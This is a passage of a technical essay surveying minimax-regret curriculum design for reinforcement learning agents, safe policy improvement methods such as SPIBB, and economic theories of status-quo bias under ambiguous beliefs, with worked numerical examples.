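If the antagonist's best attempt earns 0.82 and the protagonist averages 0.10, the adversary earns 0.72. If the goal is walled in, both agents and the adversary earn 0. But the adversary also earns nothing for a solvable level that the antagonist has not learned to solve, however large the true regret is. In some runs the two agents learned from the ordinary maze reward instead of regret. This produced more complex behaviour, perhaps because the estimate of regret depends on the other agent's luck.

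In theory, the protagonist is guaranteed to play a minimax-regret policy at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The guarantee assumes that the antagonist and the adversary act as a team and that their joint choice is the best possible reply to the protagonist. The team gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so this is a two-player zero-sum game, in which an equilibrium strategy minimises the opponent's greatest possible gain. The team can choose any level together with the best policy for it, so its greatest possible gain is the protagonist's largest regret.

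Without the assumption of teamwork, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so regret at equilibrium can't be above 0. The adversary would switch to any level with higher regret, so regret can't be above 0 on any other level either.

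Dennis and colleagues tested the method by putting the trained agents into human-designed mazes that the agents had never seen. They trained five agents with each method and gave each agent ten attempts at each maze.

| Way of choosing training levels | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Return-minimising adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Random levels | 0% | 0% |

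The 18% success rate comes from a small sample, nine successes in fifty attempts. Still, PAIRED was the only one of the three methods whose agents had any success on both mazes, and its adversary was given no description of a maze.

### Replaying and editing levels

The hard part was training the adversary. It places dozens of objects before it gets any reward, so it is hard to tell which placements helped. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) tested PAIRED on simulated racetracks. They found that its adversary settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and that the protagonist drove badly even on those.

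Jiang and colleagues' own method, robust prioritised level replay, does not train an adversary at all. A program generates levels at random, lets the agent attempt each one without learning from it, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. The agent learns only when it replays a stored level. One way to estimate regret is to subtract the return that the agent's own network predicts from the highest return it has achieved on that level. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives the probability of replaying a stored level as

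$$P_{\text{replay}}=(1-\rho)\,P_S+\rho\,P_C$$

where $P_S$ favours levels with high estimated regret and $P_C$ favours levels whose estimates are old. The second term is useful because an estimate goes out of date as the agent learns.

Jiang and colleagues derived from a theorem that the policy should not learn from the random levels the method generates. Suppose a fraction p of training uses regret-maximising levels and the rest uses random ones. At equilibrium, the policy's largest regret exceeds the smallest achievable maximum by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. At p = 0.5 the bound equals the whole range, so it guarantees nothing, and the excess falls to zero at p = 1. The robust version also drove better than the original on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, after half as many learning updates. In mazes, it did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED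 did after 3 billion.

Random search becomes less effective as levels get larger, because interesting ones become rarer. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced ACCEL, a method that also makes small random edits to levels the agent has just replayed. In the mazes, it starts from empty rooms, adds or removes blocks or moves the goal, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high. The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. On test mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and level replay's in 25%, while agents trained by the other methods failed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests minimax-regret training on a different problem, agents that pursue the wrong goal.

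### Reaching an equilibrium

The guarantees for PAIRED, level replay and ACCEL all assume that training reaches an equilibrium, which none of the three methods is sure to do. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that the proof for PAIRED treats the agent as choosing from a finite list of deterministic policies. Real agents are neural networks that choose actions with some randomness, and the theorem about zero-sum games does not carry over to them.

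Monette and colleagues gave the adversary a simpler job. It no longer builds levels, and only sets the probability $y_i$ of each level on a fixed list:

$$\min_{x}\max_{y}\;\sum_i y_i\,\text{Regret}(\pi_x,\theta_i)+\alpha H(y)$$

Here x stands for the agent's network weights, and H is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The entropy term gives the adversary a single best reply, which shifts gradually as the agent changes. If the adversary also learns much faster than the agent, it can stay close to that reply. Monette and colleagues prove that, under some further conditions, training finds a policy in a bounded number of steps at which the objective is nearly flat, so small changes to the network hardly improve it. This is a real advance on the earlier conditional guarantees, but a very different policy could still have much lower regret.

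The constant α also changes the decision rule. Leaving aside a small minimum probability for every level, the adversary's best reply weights each level by exp(regret/α). If two levels have regrets of 0.8 and 0.2, the adversary picks the first about 400 times as often as the second when α is 0.1, but only 1.8 times as often when α is 1. A small α therefore approximates minimax regret, and a large one approximates choosing levels at random. The bound on training steps grows as α shrinks, so a closer approximation to minimax regret has a weaker guarantee on training speed.

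### Scoring levels by learnability

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) chooses training levels by learnability instead of regret. A level's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate there, so it is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. The program samples thousands of random levels, keeps the most learnable, and mixes them with fresh random ones for training. In mazes and simulated robot navigation, the resulting agents did better than those from level replay and ACCEL on the levels each agent found hardest. But in the single-robot navigation task, where the researchers could rule out unsolvable levels and calculate something close to true regret, choosing levels by that regret worked about as well as choosing them by learnability, so the problem was with the usual estimates of regret rather than regret itself.

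Learnability has spread quickly. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends it for driving, where rewards tend to follow occasional events such as arriving or crashing. Monette and colleagues extended it to tasks with more than two outcomes by measuring how much an agent's returns vary on a level. Their convergence proof does not cover this score, because an agent does not minimise learnability just by maximising its return.

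Switching from regret to learnability also gives up part of the argument for minimax regret. When success earns 1 and failure 0, regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that never succeeds on the level has the highest possible regret, but its learnability is 0, the same as if it always succeeded. Developers can use learnability to identify useful practice, but not to judge which of two finished policies is better, and they can overlook a solvable level that the agent always fails.

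Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, returned to a trained adversary and used a new estimate of regret. The adversary builds each part of the maze just before the agent sees it, so the adversary gets rewards along the way instead of one at the end. The method matched or beat level replay in small mazes and did much better in large ones. However, to screen out impossible levels, it gives a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved, so it can also miss a solvable level on which the agent always fails.

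Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) found mixed results for regret-based methods in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with fourteen methods of choosing terrain and tested them on four sets of levels, for 20 combinations of robot and test. A simple rule from robotics practice, which makes the terrain harder when at least half of the attempts succeed, was in the leading group in 13 of the 20 combinations. ACCEL was in the leading group in 11, the original PAIRED reached it on only one robot, and uniformly random levels never reached it.

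Starting with easy terrain explains some of this. On one robot, the Unitree Go1, training only on easy random terrain did about as well as the simple rule on random test levels, with average success rates of 61.6% and 62.3%. On unfamiliar kinds of terrain it did worse, at 38.6% against 45.8% for the simple rule and 45.1% for ACCEL. Because these are averages, they measure how well each method trains an agent but are weak evidence of the agent's largest regret.

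Some of the shortfall may also come from the learner. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated physics tasks in which agents did better after changes that limited the size of the network's weights and altered how it learned to predict returns. Agents improved with all three methods tested, level replay, ACCEL and learnability sampling, although the rules for choosing levels stayed the same.

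## The case for changing only what is sure to improve on the current policy

Methods such as PAIRED let an agent fail in simulation as often as training requires. A hospital that wants a better treatment policy has records of the patients it treated under its current one, but it can't try one new policy after another on patients to see which works. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that mistakes can also last a long time. Developers can't quickly patch an agent that runs on many separate devices, and in crop management or clinical tests the results of a change may take years to appear.

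The simplest way to use the records is to estimate how often each action led to each result, treat the estimates as the truth, and compute the best policy. This tends to select actions that looked good by luck, which is the optimizer's curse again. If doctors gave a drug to two patients of some type and both recovered, the estimated recovery rate is 100%, and the computed policy prescribes the drug to every patient of that type. Safe policy improvement is a family of methods that depart from the current policy only where the records support a change.

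### Tolerance and confidence

The standard that a new policy π has to meet, in the form that Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, give it, is

$$\Pr\big[\rho(\pi,M^*)\ \ge\ \rho(\pi_b,M^*)-\zeta\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $\rho(\pi,M)$ is the average return of π under the model M, $M^*$ is the true model, $\pi_b$ is the baseline, ζ is the tolerance and 1 − δ is the confidence level. If the baseline averages 70, the tolerance is 2 and the confidence level is 95%, the method may produce a policy that averages less than 68 at most one time in twenty.

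A method that always returns the baseline meets this standard perfectly, so the designer also needs something to maximise. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) describes one candidate, the percentile criterion. It scores each policy by the return that the policy would reach with a chosen probability, given the designer's beliefs about which model is true. With 100 equally probable models and a confidence level of 95%, a policy's score is the sixth-lowest of its 100 returns. Laroche and colleagues start from a version that includes the baseline. It maximises the average return over the models, but only among policies that have a probability of at least 1 − δ of falling no more than ζ below the baseline's return.

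This version still needs a prior, because the designer's beliefs after seeing the records depend partly on their beliefs beforehand. A designer with such beliefs could simply maximise expected utility, and the extra condition lowers the average return whenever it changes the choice, so defenders of the condition need a further reason for it. They might say that falling below the current policy does harm that the reward leaves out, or that they trust their prior enough to rule out models but not enough to average over them.

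The percentile criterion is also very hard to compute. Designers usually build an uncertainty set that contains the true model with high probability and guard against the worst model in it instead, but this can be far too cautious. In an example from Lobo and colleagues, an action has three possible results, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The designer believes roughly what someone would after seeing the first two results ten times each and the third once. At 80% confidence, the worst model in a standard uncertainty set gives the action an average reward of 0.025, while the percentile criterion gives it more than six times as much. The gap arises because the set allows for errors in every direction, including errors in the split between the first two results, which has no effect on the reward.

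### The same model on both sides

Petrik and colleagues use an uncertainty set too, but they apply it to the gain over the baseline instead of the return. Their objective is the rule of guaranteed improvement from the warehouse example, with Ξ as the uncertainty set:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\ \big[\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big]$$

The set's bound on the total error in an action's transition probabilities shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so halving the bound takes four times as many records. The baseline scores zero, so the chosen policy, which has the highest score, scores at least zero. This means it does at least as well as the baseline under every model in the set. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore safe without any tolerance for doing worse than the baseline.

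It matters that the same model ξ appears in both terms. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the designer knows the first of two situations well but not the second. The baseline makes a small mistake in the first and acts correctly in the second, where the result depends heavily on which model is true. The best policy corrects the mistake and otherwise follows the baseline.

| Policy | Return under model 1 | Return under model 2 |
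|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| Best policy | 11 | −9 |
| Gain | 1 | 1 |

The baseline returns 10 under one model and −10 under the other, and the best policy returns 1 more under each. The common safety test rejects the best policy because its worst return, −9, is below the baseline's best, 10. A policy that added the same amount under both models would have to add 20 to pass. Both policies run the same risk in the second situation. Subtracting the baseline's return from the new policy's under the same model cancels that risk, but the test counts it twice. Petrik and colleagues show that the test can make a designer miss an arbitrarily large improvement.

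The same subtraction explains their coin-toss example, in which each of two alternatives beats the baseline by 1 under a different one of two models and ties with it under the other. A policy that picks the first alternative with probability p gains p under one model and 1 − p under the other. Its guaranteed gain is the smaller of these, which is largest at p = 1/2. Restricting the search to deterministic policies would reduce the guaranteed gain to zero.

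However, the guarantee holds only on average over the coin toss. In this example neither alternative does worse than the baseline, so the toss carries no risk. In the warehouse example, a manager who mixes A and C and draws A still loses 4 if the supplier fails. A hospital that randomises separately for thousands of patients will come close to the average, but a firm that tosses the coin once and keeps the result for a year may end up far from it.

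### What the rule guarantees and what it costs to compute

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best possible policy, a comparison that the rule itself never makes:

$$\text{shortfall}\ \le\ \min\left\{\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\bar e_{\pi^*}+\bar e_{\pi_b}\big),\ \text{baseline's own shortfall}\right\}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible reward. The two $\bar e$ terms are the average error bounds in the situations that the best policy and the baseline visit, so errors in situations that neither policy reaches do not affect this bound. The corresponding bound for a designer who simply trusts the estimated model depends instead on the largest error anywhere.

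The first part of the bound is seldom informative. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fraction equals 760 times $R_{\max}$, while no policy can fall short by more than 40 times $R_{\max}$. The first part is therefore informative only if the two average errors add up to less than about 0.05, on a scale where each can reach 2. With less accurate models, the bound guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

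Finding the policy that Petrik and colleagues' rule selects is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Maximin is easier because an imaginary opponent who wants to lower one policy's return can choose the worst transition probabilities separately for each situation and action. Under Petrik and colleagues' rule, the opponent wants a model that is bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, and each choice of probabilities can affect both returns. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard under this rule.

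The problem becomes tractable if the designer knows exactly what the baseline's actions lead to. The baseline's return is then the same under every model, so subtracting it does not change how policies rank, and the rule selects the maximin policy, which a computer can find in polynomial time. Petrik and colleagues base a practical approximation on this result. They set the error to zero for the baseline's actions, because most of the records come from those actions, and keep it for all others. Laroche and colleagues object that a baseline with some randomness may occasionally take every available action, in which case the approximation sets every error to zero and treats the estimated model as exact.

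*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces ARMOR, a later method that applies the same objective to neural networks. One network learns the policy, while an adversary searches for the model under which the policy does worst relative to the baseline. The paper warns that the guarantee fails if this search stops far from the worst model.

The rule is much simpler for one-off decisions, such as whether to treat each type of patient. Jin and colleagues prove that in these cases it keeps the baseline's decision for every type whose range of possible treatment effects includes zero. If the baseline is not to treat and the effect lies between −1 and 4, the rule recommends no treatment. Minimax regret recommends treatment, because the possible loss from leaving the patient untreated is four times the possible loss from treating. Expected utility also favours treatment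 unless the prior puts heavy weight near the bottom of the range. The economist Truman Bewley's inertia rule recommends the same decisions as the baseline rule, for reasons related to incomplete beliefs.

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) applies this kind of caution through two checks. The learned policy can abstain in some cases, which the baseline then decides. The designer adopts the combined policy only if a lower confidence bound on its gain over the baseline exceeds a set threshold. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the rate of wrongly certified policies stayed at or below 5%.

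### SPIBB: copying the baseline where records are scarce

Laroche and colleagues look for a method that is easy to compute. They use the baseline as a floor instead of maximising the guaranteed gain. Their target is the policy with the highest return in the estimated model, among those that stay within ζ of the baseline under every model in the uncertainty set. This is also too hard to solve exactly, so they restrict the search to policies whose gain or loss the records can measure. They call the method safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline. It works as follows:

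1. Count how often each action appears in the records for each situation, and estimate the model from the observed frequencies.
2. Mark every pair of a situation and an action whose count is below a threshold, $N_\wedge$.
3. For each marked pair, copy the probability with which the baseline takes that action.
4. In each situation, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value, which includes the later rewards it leads to.
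5. Recalculate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose a hospital has 400 records of one type of patient and sets the threshold at 50. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Treatment | Records | Estimated value | Baseline | Best for the estimated model | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 208 | 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 139 | 8 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.85 |
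| Y | 35 | 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Z | 18 | 12 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

Y and Z fall below the threshold, so SPIBB copies their probabilities from the baseline. It moves the remaining 0.85 of the probability to X, which has a higher estimated value than W. The estimated average rises from 6.7 under the baseline to 7.7. A designer who trusted the estimated model would give everyone Z and expect an average of 12.

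Now suppose that Z's good results were luck and its true value is 2. The policy that always uses Z earns 2, the baseline earns 6.2 and SPIBB earns 7.2. SPIBB still gains exactly 1 over the baseline, because both use Z equally often and its value cancels out. The same cancellation occurs in Petrik and colleagues' example, but SPIBB achieves it by copying the baseline's probabilities instead of searching for the worst model. If Z really is worth 12, however, the hospital earns 4.3 less per patient with SPIBB than it could.

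A defender of expected utility would shrink the estimates towards a prior instead. Suppose results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20, and the hospital expects a treatment to be worth about 7, give or take 2. Shrinkage then puts Z at 7.8 and X at 7.6, so Z is the better choice. If the prior is 7 give or take 1, both come out close to 7.2, with X slightly ahead. The best choice therefore depends on the width of the prior, which the hospital may have little basis for choosing. SPIBB does not need that number, but its user has to choose a threshold, and a threshold of 15 would have given everyone Z.

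Copying also keeps Z in use. If 5% of patients of this type still receive Z, it will pass the threshold after about 640 more of them, and the hospital can then judge it properly. SPIBB preserves whatever exploration the baseline already does, though it was not designed for exploration.

### What the theorem guarantees

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

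$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\big[\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\big]$$

$V_{\max}$ is a bound on the size of any return, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $\hat M$ is the estimated model. The first term is an allowance for errors in that model, and the bracket is the gain the model predicts. If the predicted gain is 8, the new policy is at most 2 worse than the baseline with an allowance of 10, and at least 3 better with an allowance of 5.

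The theorem therefore guarantees an actual improvement only when the predicted gain exceeds the allowance, which takes a lot of data. A higher threshold shrinks the allowance, but it also shrinks the predicted gain because it leaves fewer actions that SPIBB may change. At a high enough threshold, SPIBB returns the baseline.

The proof works even though the new policy still takes actions whose results nobody knows well, and may reach some situations more often than the baseline did and copy rare actions there. Laroche and colleagues handle this by treating a well-recorded action, plus any rare actions the baseline takes right after it, as one long action that ends at the next well-recorded choice. If the records contain the first action 139 times, they also contain 139 samples of the whole sequence. The hospital doesn't need to know what each rare treatment does, only what usually follows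 when its doctors choose as they always have. The proof therefore assumes that the baseline produced the records.

The guarantee covers finite lists of situations and actions that a program can count. Laroche and colleagues also made a version for neural networks, which replaces the counts with a measure of how similar a new situation is to recorded ones. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to agents that keep learning while they act, and shows that performance rises steadily if each update stays within a defined neighbourhood of the current policy. The baseline in this method is always the current policy, so it moves as the agent learns, and many small steps can take the agent far from where it started.

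### Looser versions of the rule

SPIBB keeps giving treatment Y to 10% of patients because Y has few records, even though its estimated value is low. Laroche and colleagues' looser variant can lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. It drops Y, gives X to 95% of patients and leaves Z at 5%, which raises the estimated average from 7.7 to 8.2.

This variant has no safety guarantee, because it relies on an estimate that SPIBB would ignore. If Y's results were unlucky and its true value is 12, replacing it with X loses 0.4 per patient. The variant still did better than the strict version in most of Laroche and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that a sensible baseline takes some actions rarely because they are bad. A hospital that plans to update its policy repeatedly has more reason to keep the strict version, because if it stops using Y, it will never find out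 that Y was underrated.

Both versions treat a count of 49 very differently from a count of 51. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget, ε, for each situation:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a|s)-\pi_b(a|s)\big|\ \le\ \varepsilon$$

Each change in an action's probability uses up budget in proportion to that action's error bound e. With 50 types of patient, four treatments and a confidence level of 95%, the paper's formula gives error bounds of 0.29 for W, 0.36 for X, 0.72 for Y and 1.00 for Z. A budget of 0.2 would let the hospital move 0.31 of the probability from W to X, or 0.15 from W to Z. The move to Z raises the estimated average more, so the hospital can try a promising but little-known treatment on a few more patients. SPIBB is the special case in which any change to a rarely tried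 action's probability would use up an infinite amount of budget.

Nadjahi and colleagues offered two proofs that soft bootstrapping is safe. One requires the new policy to favour, in every situation, actions estimated to be at least as good as the baseline's, but their full algorithms do not enforce this. The other assumes that the error bounds do not grow too fast from one step to the next. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption often fails. For example, if an action leads to four equally probable situations, each has about a quarter of the records, so the error bound doubles. With a discount factor of 0.95, the proof allows it to grow by only about 5%.

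Scholl and colleagues repaired the algorithm by adding the missing requirement, using average returns taken directly from the records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the repaired version falls short of the baseline by no more than $\varepsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $G_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible return. At a discount factor of 0.95, that is 20ε times $G_{\max}$. Two returns can't differ by more than twice $G_{\max}$, so the guarantee rules nothing out unless the budget ε is below 0.1, and the hospital's budget is 0.2.

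### When plain caution means doing nothing

So far the baseline has mostly made the designer more cautious. *Safe Output Feedback Improvement with Baselines* (Zhang, Mattsson and Zachariah, 2024) shows, for industrial control, that it can make the designer less cautious than maximin would. The paper's simplest controller measures the gap between a machine's desired and actual output and responds in proportion to it, with a strength called the gain, K. The designer has noisy measurements of how the machine reacts to inputs and wants the controlled machine to behave like a given reference.

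Engineers often choose the gain with the lowest worst-case cost over the uncertainty set, which is maximin with costs in place of utilities. With 200 measurements, this rule gave a gain close to zero, although the best gain for the true machine was 0.5. A controller with zero gain does nothing, so its cost is the same for every possible machine, while any nonzero gain might be wrong for one of them.

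An invented example shows why a baseline changes the result. Suppose a controller with gain K has a cost of 1 − 0.4K + 4K² if the machine is sensitive and (1 − K)² if it is sluggish, and the existing controller has a gain of 0.5.

| Gain | Cost, sensitive machine | Cost, sluggish machine | Highest cost | Largest increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.90 | **0.99** | 0.65 |
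| 0.4 | 1.48 | 0.36 | 1.48 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 (baseline) | 1.80 | 0.25 | 1.80 | **0** |
| 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.16 | 2.20 | 0.40 |

The worst-case rule picks a gain of 0.05, which is hardly better than no controller. A gain below 0.5 performs worse than 0.5 if the machine is sluggish, and a gain above 0.5 performs worse if it is sensitive, so the baseline rule keeps 0.5. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, when the existing gain was above or below the best value, the baseline rule likewise kept it or moved to a better one. When the existing gain was already the best, the result was slightly off because the program checked 1,523 sampled machines instead of all possible ones. Both rules' choices approached 0.5 as the amount of data grew.

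They also compared the rules on a more complicated controller with six parameters, in 100 runs. With little data, the worst-case rule produced controllers that matched the reference poorly. Controllers chosen by trusting the estimated model did slightly better than the baseline on average, but their performance varied widely between runs. The controllers from the baseline rule were almost always better than the baseline.

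The invented example also shows a weakness of the baseline rule. If the machine is sensitive, the existing controller has a cost of 1.8, and switching it off would reduce the cost to 1. The rule keeps the controller anyway, because it limits only how much worse a change could make things. Zhang and colleagues assume that the existing controller already performs acceptably. If it has done so for years, that is evidence that the machine is not the sensitive one. A designer who uses this evidence can remove the sensitive machine from the uncertainty set, and the rule then raises the gain to 1. Without such a record, the case for anchoring on the existing controller is much weaker.

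### When the baseline itself is unsafe

The word "safe" in safe policy improvement means only "probably not much worse than before". Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stress that SPIBB needs a safe baseline, because it copies the baseline wherever records are scarce. If the hospital's doctors occasionally give a dangerous drug, the policy SPIBB produces will keep recommending it at the same rate until there are enough records to judge it.

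Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which restricts the available actions before policy improvement begins. They use the records to calculate a range for each transition probability, so that, with high probability, every range contains the true value. For each action in each situation, they then calculate the chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe situation, assuming the worst probabilities within those ranges and the best choices afterwards. The shield allows only actions whose chance meets a threshold. On four benchmarks, it prevented unsafe policies in most cases and improved both average and worst-case performance, particularly when data were scarce.

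The shield provides an absolute standard, which the comparison with the baseline lacks, but it requires more information from the designer, who must list the unsafe situations and know which transitions are possible, though not how probable each one is. A hospital's list can include death and organ failure but will omit any harm that nobody has thought of.

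## The case for keeping the status quo when beliefs do not settle the choice

Thirty years before Petrik and colleagues proposed guaranteed improvement, economists reached a very similar rule by asking what to do when beliefs are too vague to rank the options. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, turned this distinction into a formal theory. He dropped completeness from a standard version of Savage's axioms and added an assumption of inertia, which says that the chooser leaves the status quo only for something they prefer.

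### Preferences with gaps

Without completeness, a chooser can have no preference between two options and yet not be indifferent. Indifference is fragile, since adding a dollar to either option breaks the tie, whereas a gap in the ranking can survive the extra dollar. A set of priors produces such gaps. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, give the test in this form: the chooser prefers option $a$ to the status quo $b$ only if

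$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)\;>\;\sum_s p(s)\,u(b,s)\quad\text{for every prior } p \text{ in the set } P$$

Suppose the warehouse manager knows only that the probability of steady demand is between 0.2 and 0.8. Each policy's average gain over B changes linearly with this probability, so checking the two endpoints is enough.

| Option | Average gain over B at 0.2 | Average gain over B at 0.8 | Better than B under every prior? |
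|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | 8.8 | No |
| D | 0.4 | 4.6 | Yes |
| E | 1.2 | 1.8 | Yes |
| C | 2.4 | −2.4 | No |

The manager cannot rank A against B, and adding half a point to A in both states would not change that.

Bewley needs the inertia rule because people must still choose when the ranking has a gap. If A and B are the only policies available, one of them has to run tomorrow, and the set of priors does not settle which. Under the inertia rule, B stays because it is the current policy. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), offers three definitions of inertia, and its central problem is to make the idea precise and defend it as rational.

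Keeping the status quo is hard to defend when a manager's beliefs do not rank policies A and B. A manager running B would keep B, but one with the same beliefs who was already running A would keep A, so the reason for staying has to come from something other than the missing ranking. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, suggests that the status quo is the obvious choice when a comparison is hard, and that people worry less about making a mistake with something familiar. A defender of expected utility would reply that familiarity belongs in the probabilities. The dispute about money pumps also extends to rankings that leave some options unranked against each other.

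D and E both beat B under every prior, so the manager should leave B. Even with inertia, the theory does not determine which of the two to adopt, because E is 0.8 ahead of D at one end of the range and D is 2.8 ahead of E at the other.

### Deriving the priors from the bias

Ortoleva runs the argument backwards, from behaviour to beliefs. He assumes that a person has a complete ranking of the options for every possible status quo, plus one for when there is none. Three of his five axioms are close to standard ones. The person leaves the status quo for anything better in every state, tiny changes to the options do not cause sudden reversals, and mixing the status quo and its rival with the same third option does not affect the decision to stay or leave. The other two connect the rankings:

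- **Status quo irrelevance.** If two options both beat the status quo, the person ranks them as if there were no status quo. Someone whose default dinner is pet food should choose between a French and an Italian restaurant as anyone else would.
- **Status quo bias.** If a person would move from one option to another, or likes the second at least as much when there is no status quo, they strictly prefer the second once it is the status quo.

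Anyone who obeys all five axioms behaves as though they had a set of priors and left the status quo only for an option that is at least as good under every prior and better under some. Bewley assumes that preferences are incomplete, so that some options cannot be ranked, and adds an inertia assumption, under which people keep the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. Ortoleva starts from a bias toward the status quo and derives the incompleteness from it.

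If the person also satisfies independence when there is no status quo, they have a single leading prior inside the set and use it to choose among the options that pass. With the original probability of 0.7 for steady demand as the leading prior, D has a higher average than E, so the manager adopts D. The manager would have picked A with no status quo, so the status quo changes the choice even though the manager abandons it.

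Ortoleva uses the same effect to explain why shares might have to sell at a discount. In his example, a risk-neutral investor with uninvested money can buy a bond or a share with the same expected payoff under the leading prior. The bond is certain to beat doing nothing. At the same price, the share would lose money under the most pessimistic prior, so the investor buys the bond. An economist who ignored the status quo would wrongly conclude that the investor dislikes risk.

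An observer can also infer the set of priors from the manager's choices. If the manager would switch from B to D but not to A, the lowest probability of steady demand in the set must be at least 1/7 and below 1/4. This partly answers Binmore's doubt that someone who cannot settle on one prior will arrive at a well-defined set, because the manager doesn't need to know the set as long as their choices obey the axioms.

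However, the theorem does not justify the bias. The status quo bias axiom rules out ties between the status quo and an otherwise equally good rival. Such ties are unavoidable under a single prior, so the axiom itself forces the set of priors to contain more than one. A manager who obeyed the axioms but kept B out of habit would also appear to have a set of priors, and Bostrom and Ord would still have reason to suspect that manager of bias.

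Some evidence supports the model as a description of how people choose. People usually avoid bets with unknown odds, but Ortoleva cites an experiment by Roca and colleagues in which people who already held such a bet tended to keep it, even when they could exchange it for one with known odds.

Ortoleva adapted the two connecting axioms from *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005), whose theory includes ordinary rational choice as a special case. The chooser in that theory has several utility functions, where Ortoleva's has several priors, and leaves the status quo only for an option that is better according to every utility function. Someone might, for example, change jobs only if the new one has better pay and a shorter commute. Conflicting aims can therefore produce inertia even when the odds are known. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu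 and Ok, 2013) gives a more general model, in which what a person already has rules out some options and the person maximises utility over the rest.

### Tolerating small losses

The unanimity test rejects an option for any expected loss under any prior, however small. At worst, A loses 0.8 to B, and at best it gains 8.8. Savochkin (2014), in *Mistake Aversion and a Theory of Robust Decision Making*, proposes a rule with some tolerance. His chooser has a leading prior $p_0$ but worries about the losses that would follow if it were wrong. The rule is

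$$\max_a\ U_{p_0}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_q(a)\ \ge\ k(q)\,U_q(b)\ \text{ for every plausible prior } q$$

where $U_q$ is expected utility under $q$ and $b$ is the default, an option that the chooser regards as safe. The number $k(q)$ is the fraction of the default's expected utility that the chooser insists on keeping if $q$ turns out to be right. At 0.95, the chooser accepts a 5% loss. At 0, the prior $q$ has no influence, and if $k$ is 0 for every prior, the rule is plain expected utility.

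When the probability of steady demand is 0.2, B averages 5.6 and A averages 4.8, about 86% as much. If the manager sets $k$ at 0.9 for every prior in the range, A fails and the manager adopts D. If $k$ is 0.85, A passes, and the manager chooses it using the leading prior.

The tolerance can also vary between priors. In one of Savochkin's examples, $k$ is 1 at the leading prior and falls steadily to 0 at a set distance from it, so more distant priors count less. In Ortoleva's model, a prior either counts fully or not at all, roughly as if $k$ could only be 0 or 1.

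Savochkin derives his rule from ten axioms, and status quo bias is not among them. He treats the default as a blame-free point of reference that is no more attractive for being the default. If two options are equally good under the leading prior and each is within the tolerance of the other, his chooser is indifferent between them whichever is the default, which violates Ortoleva's axiom.

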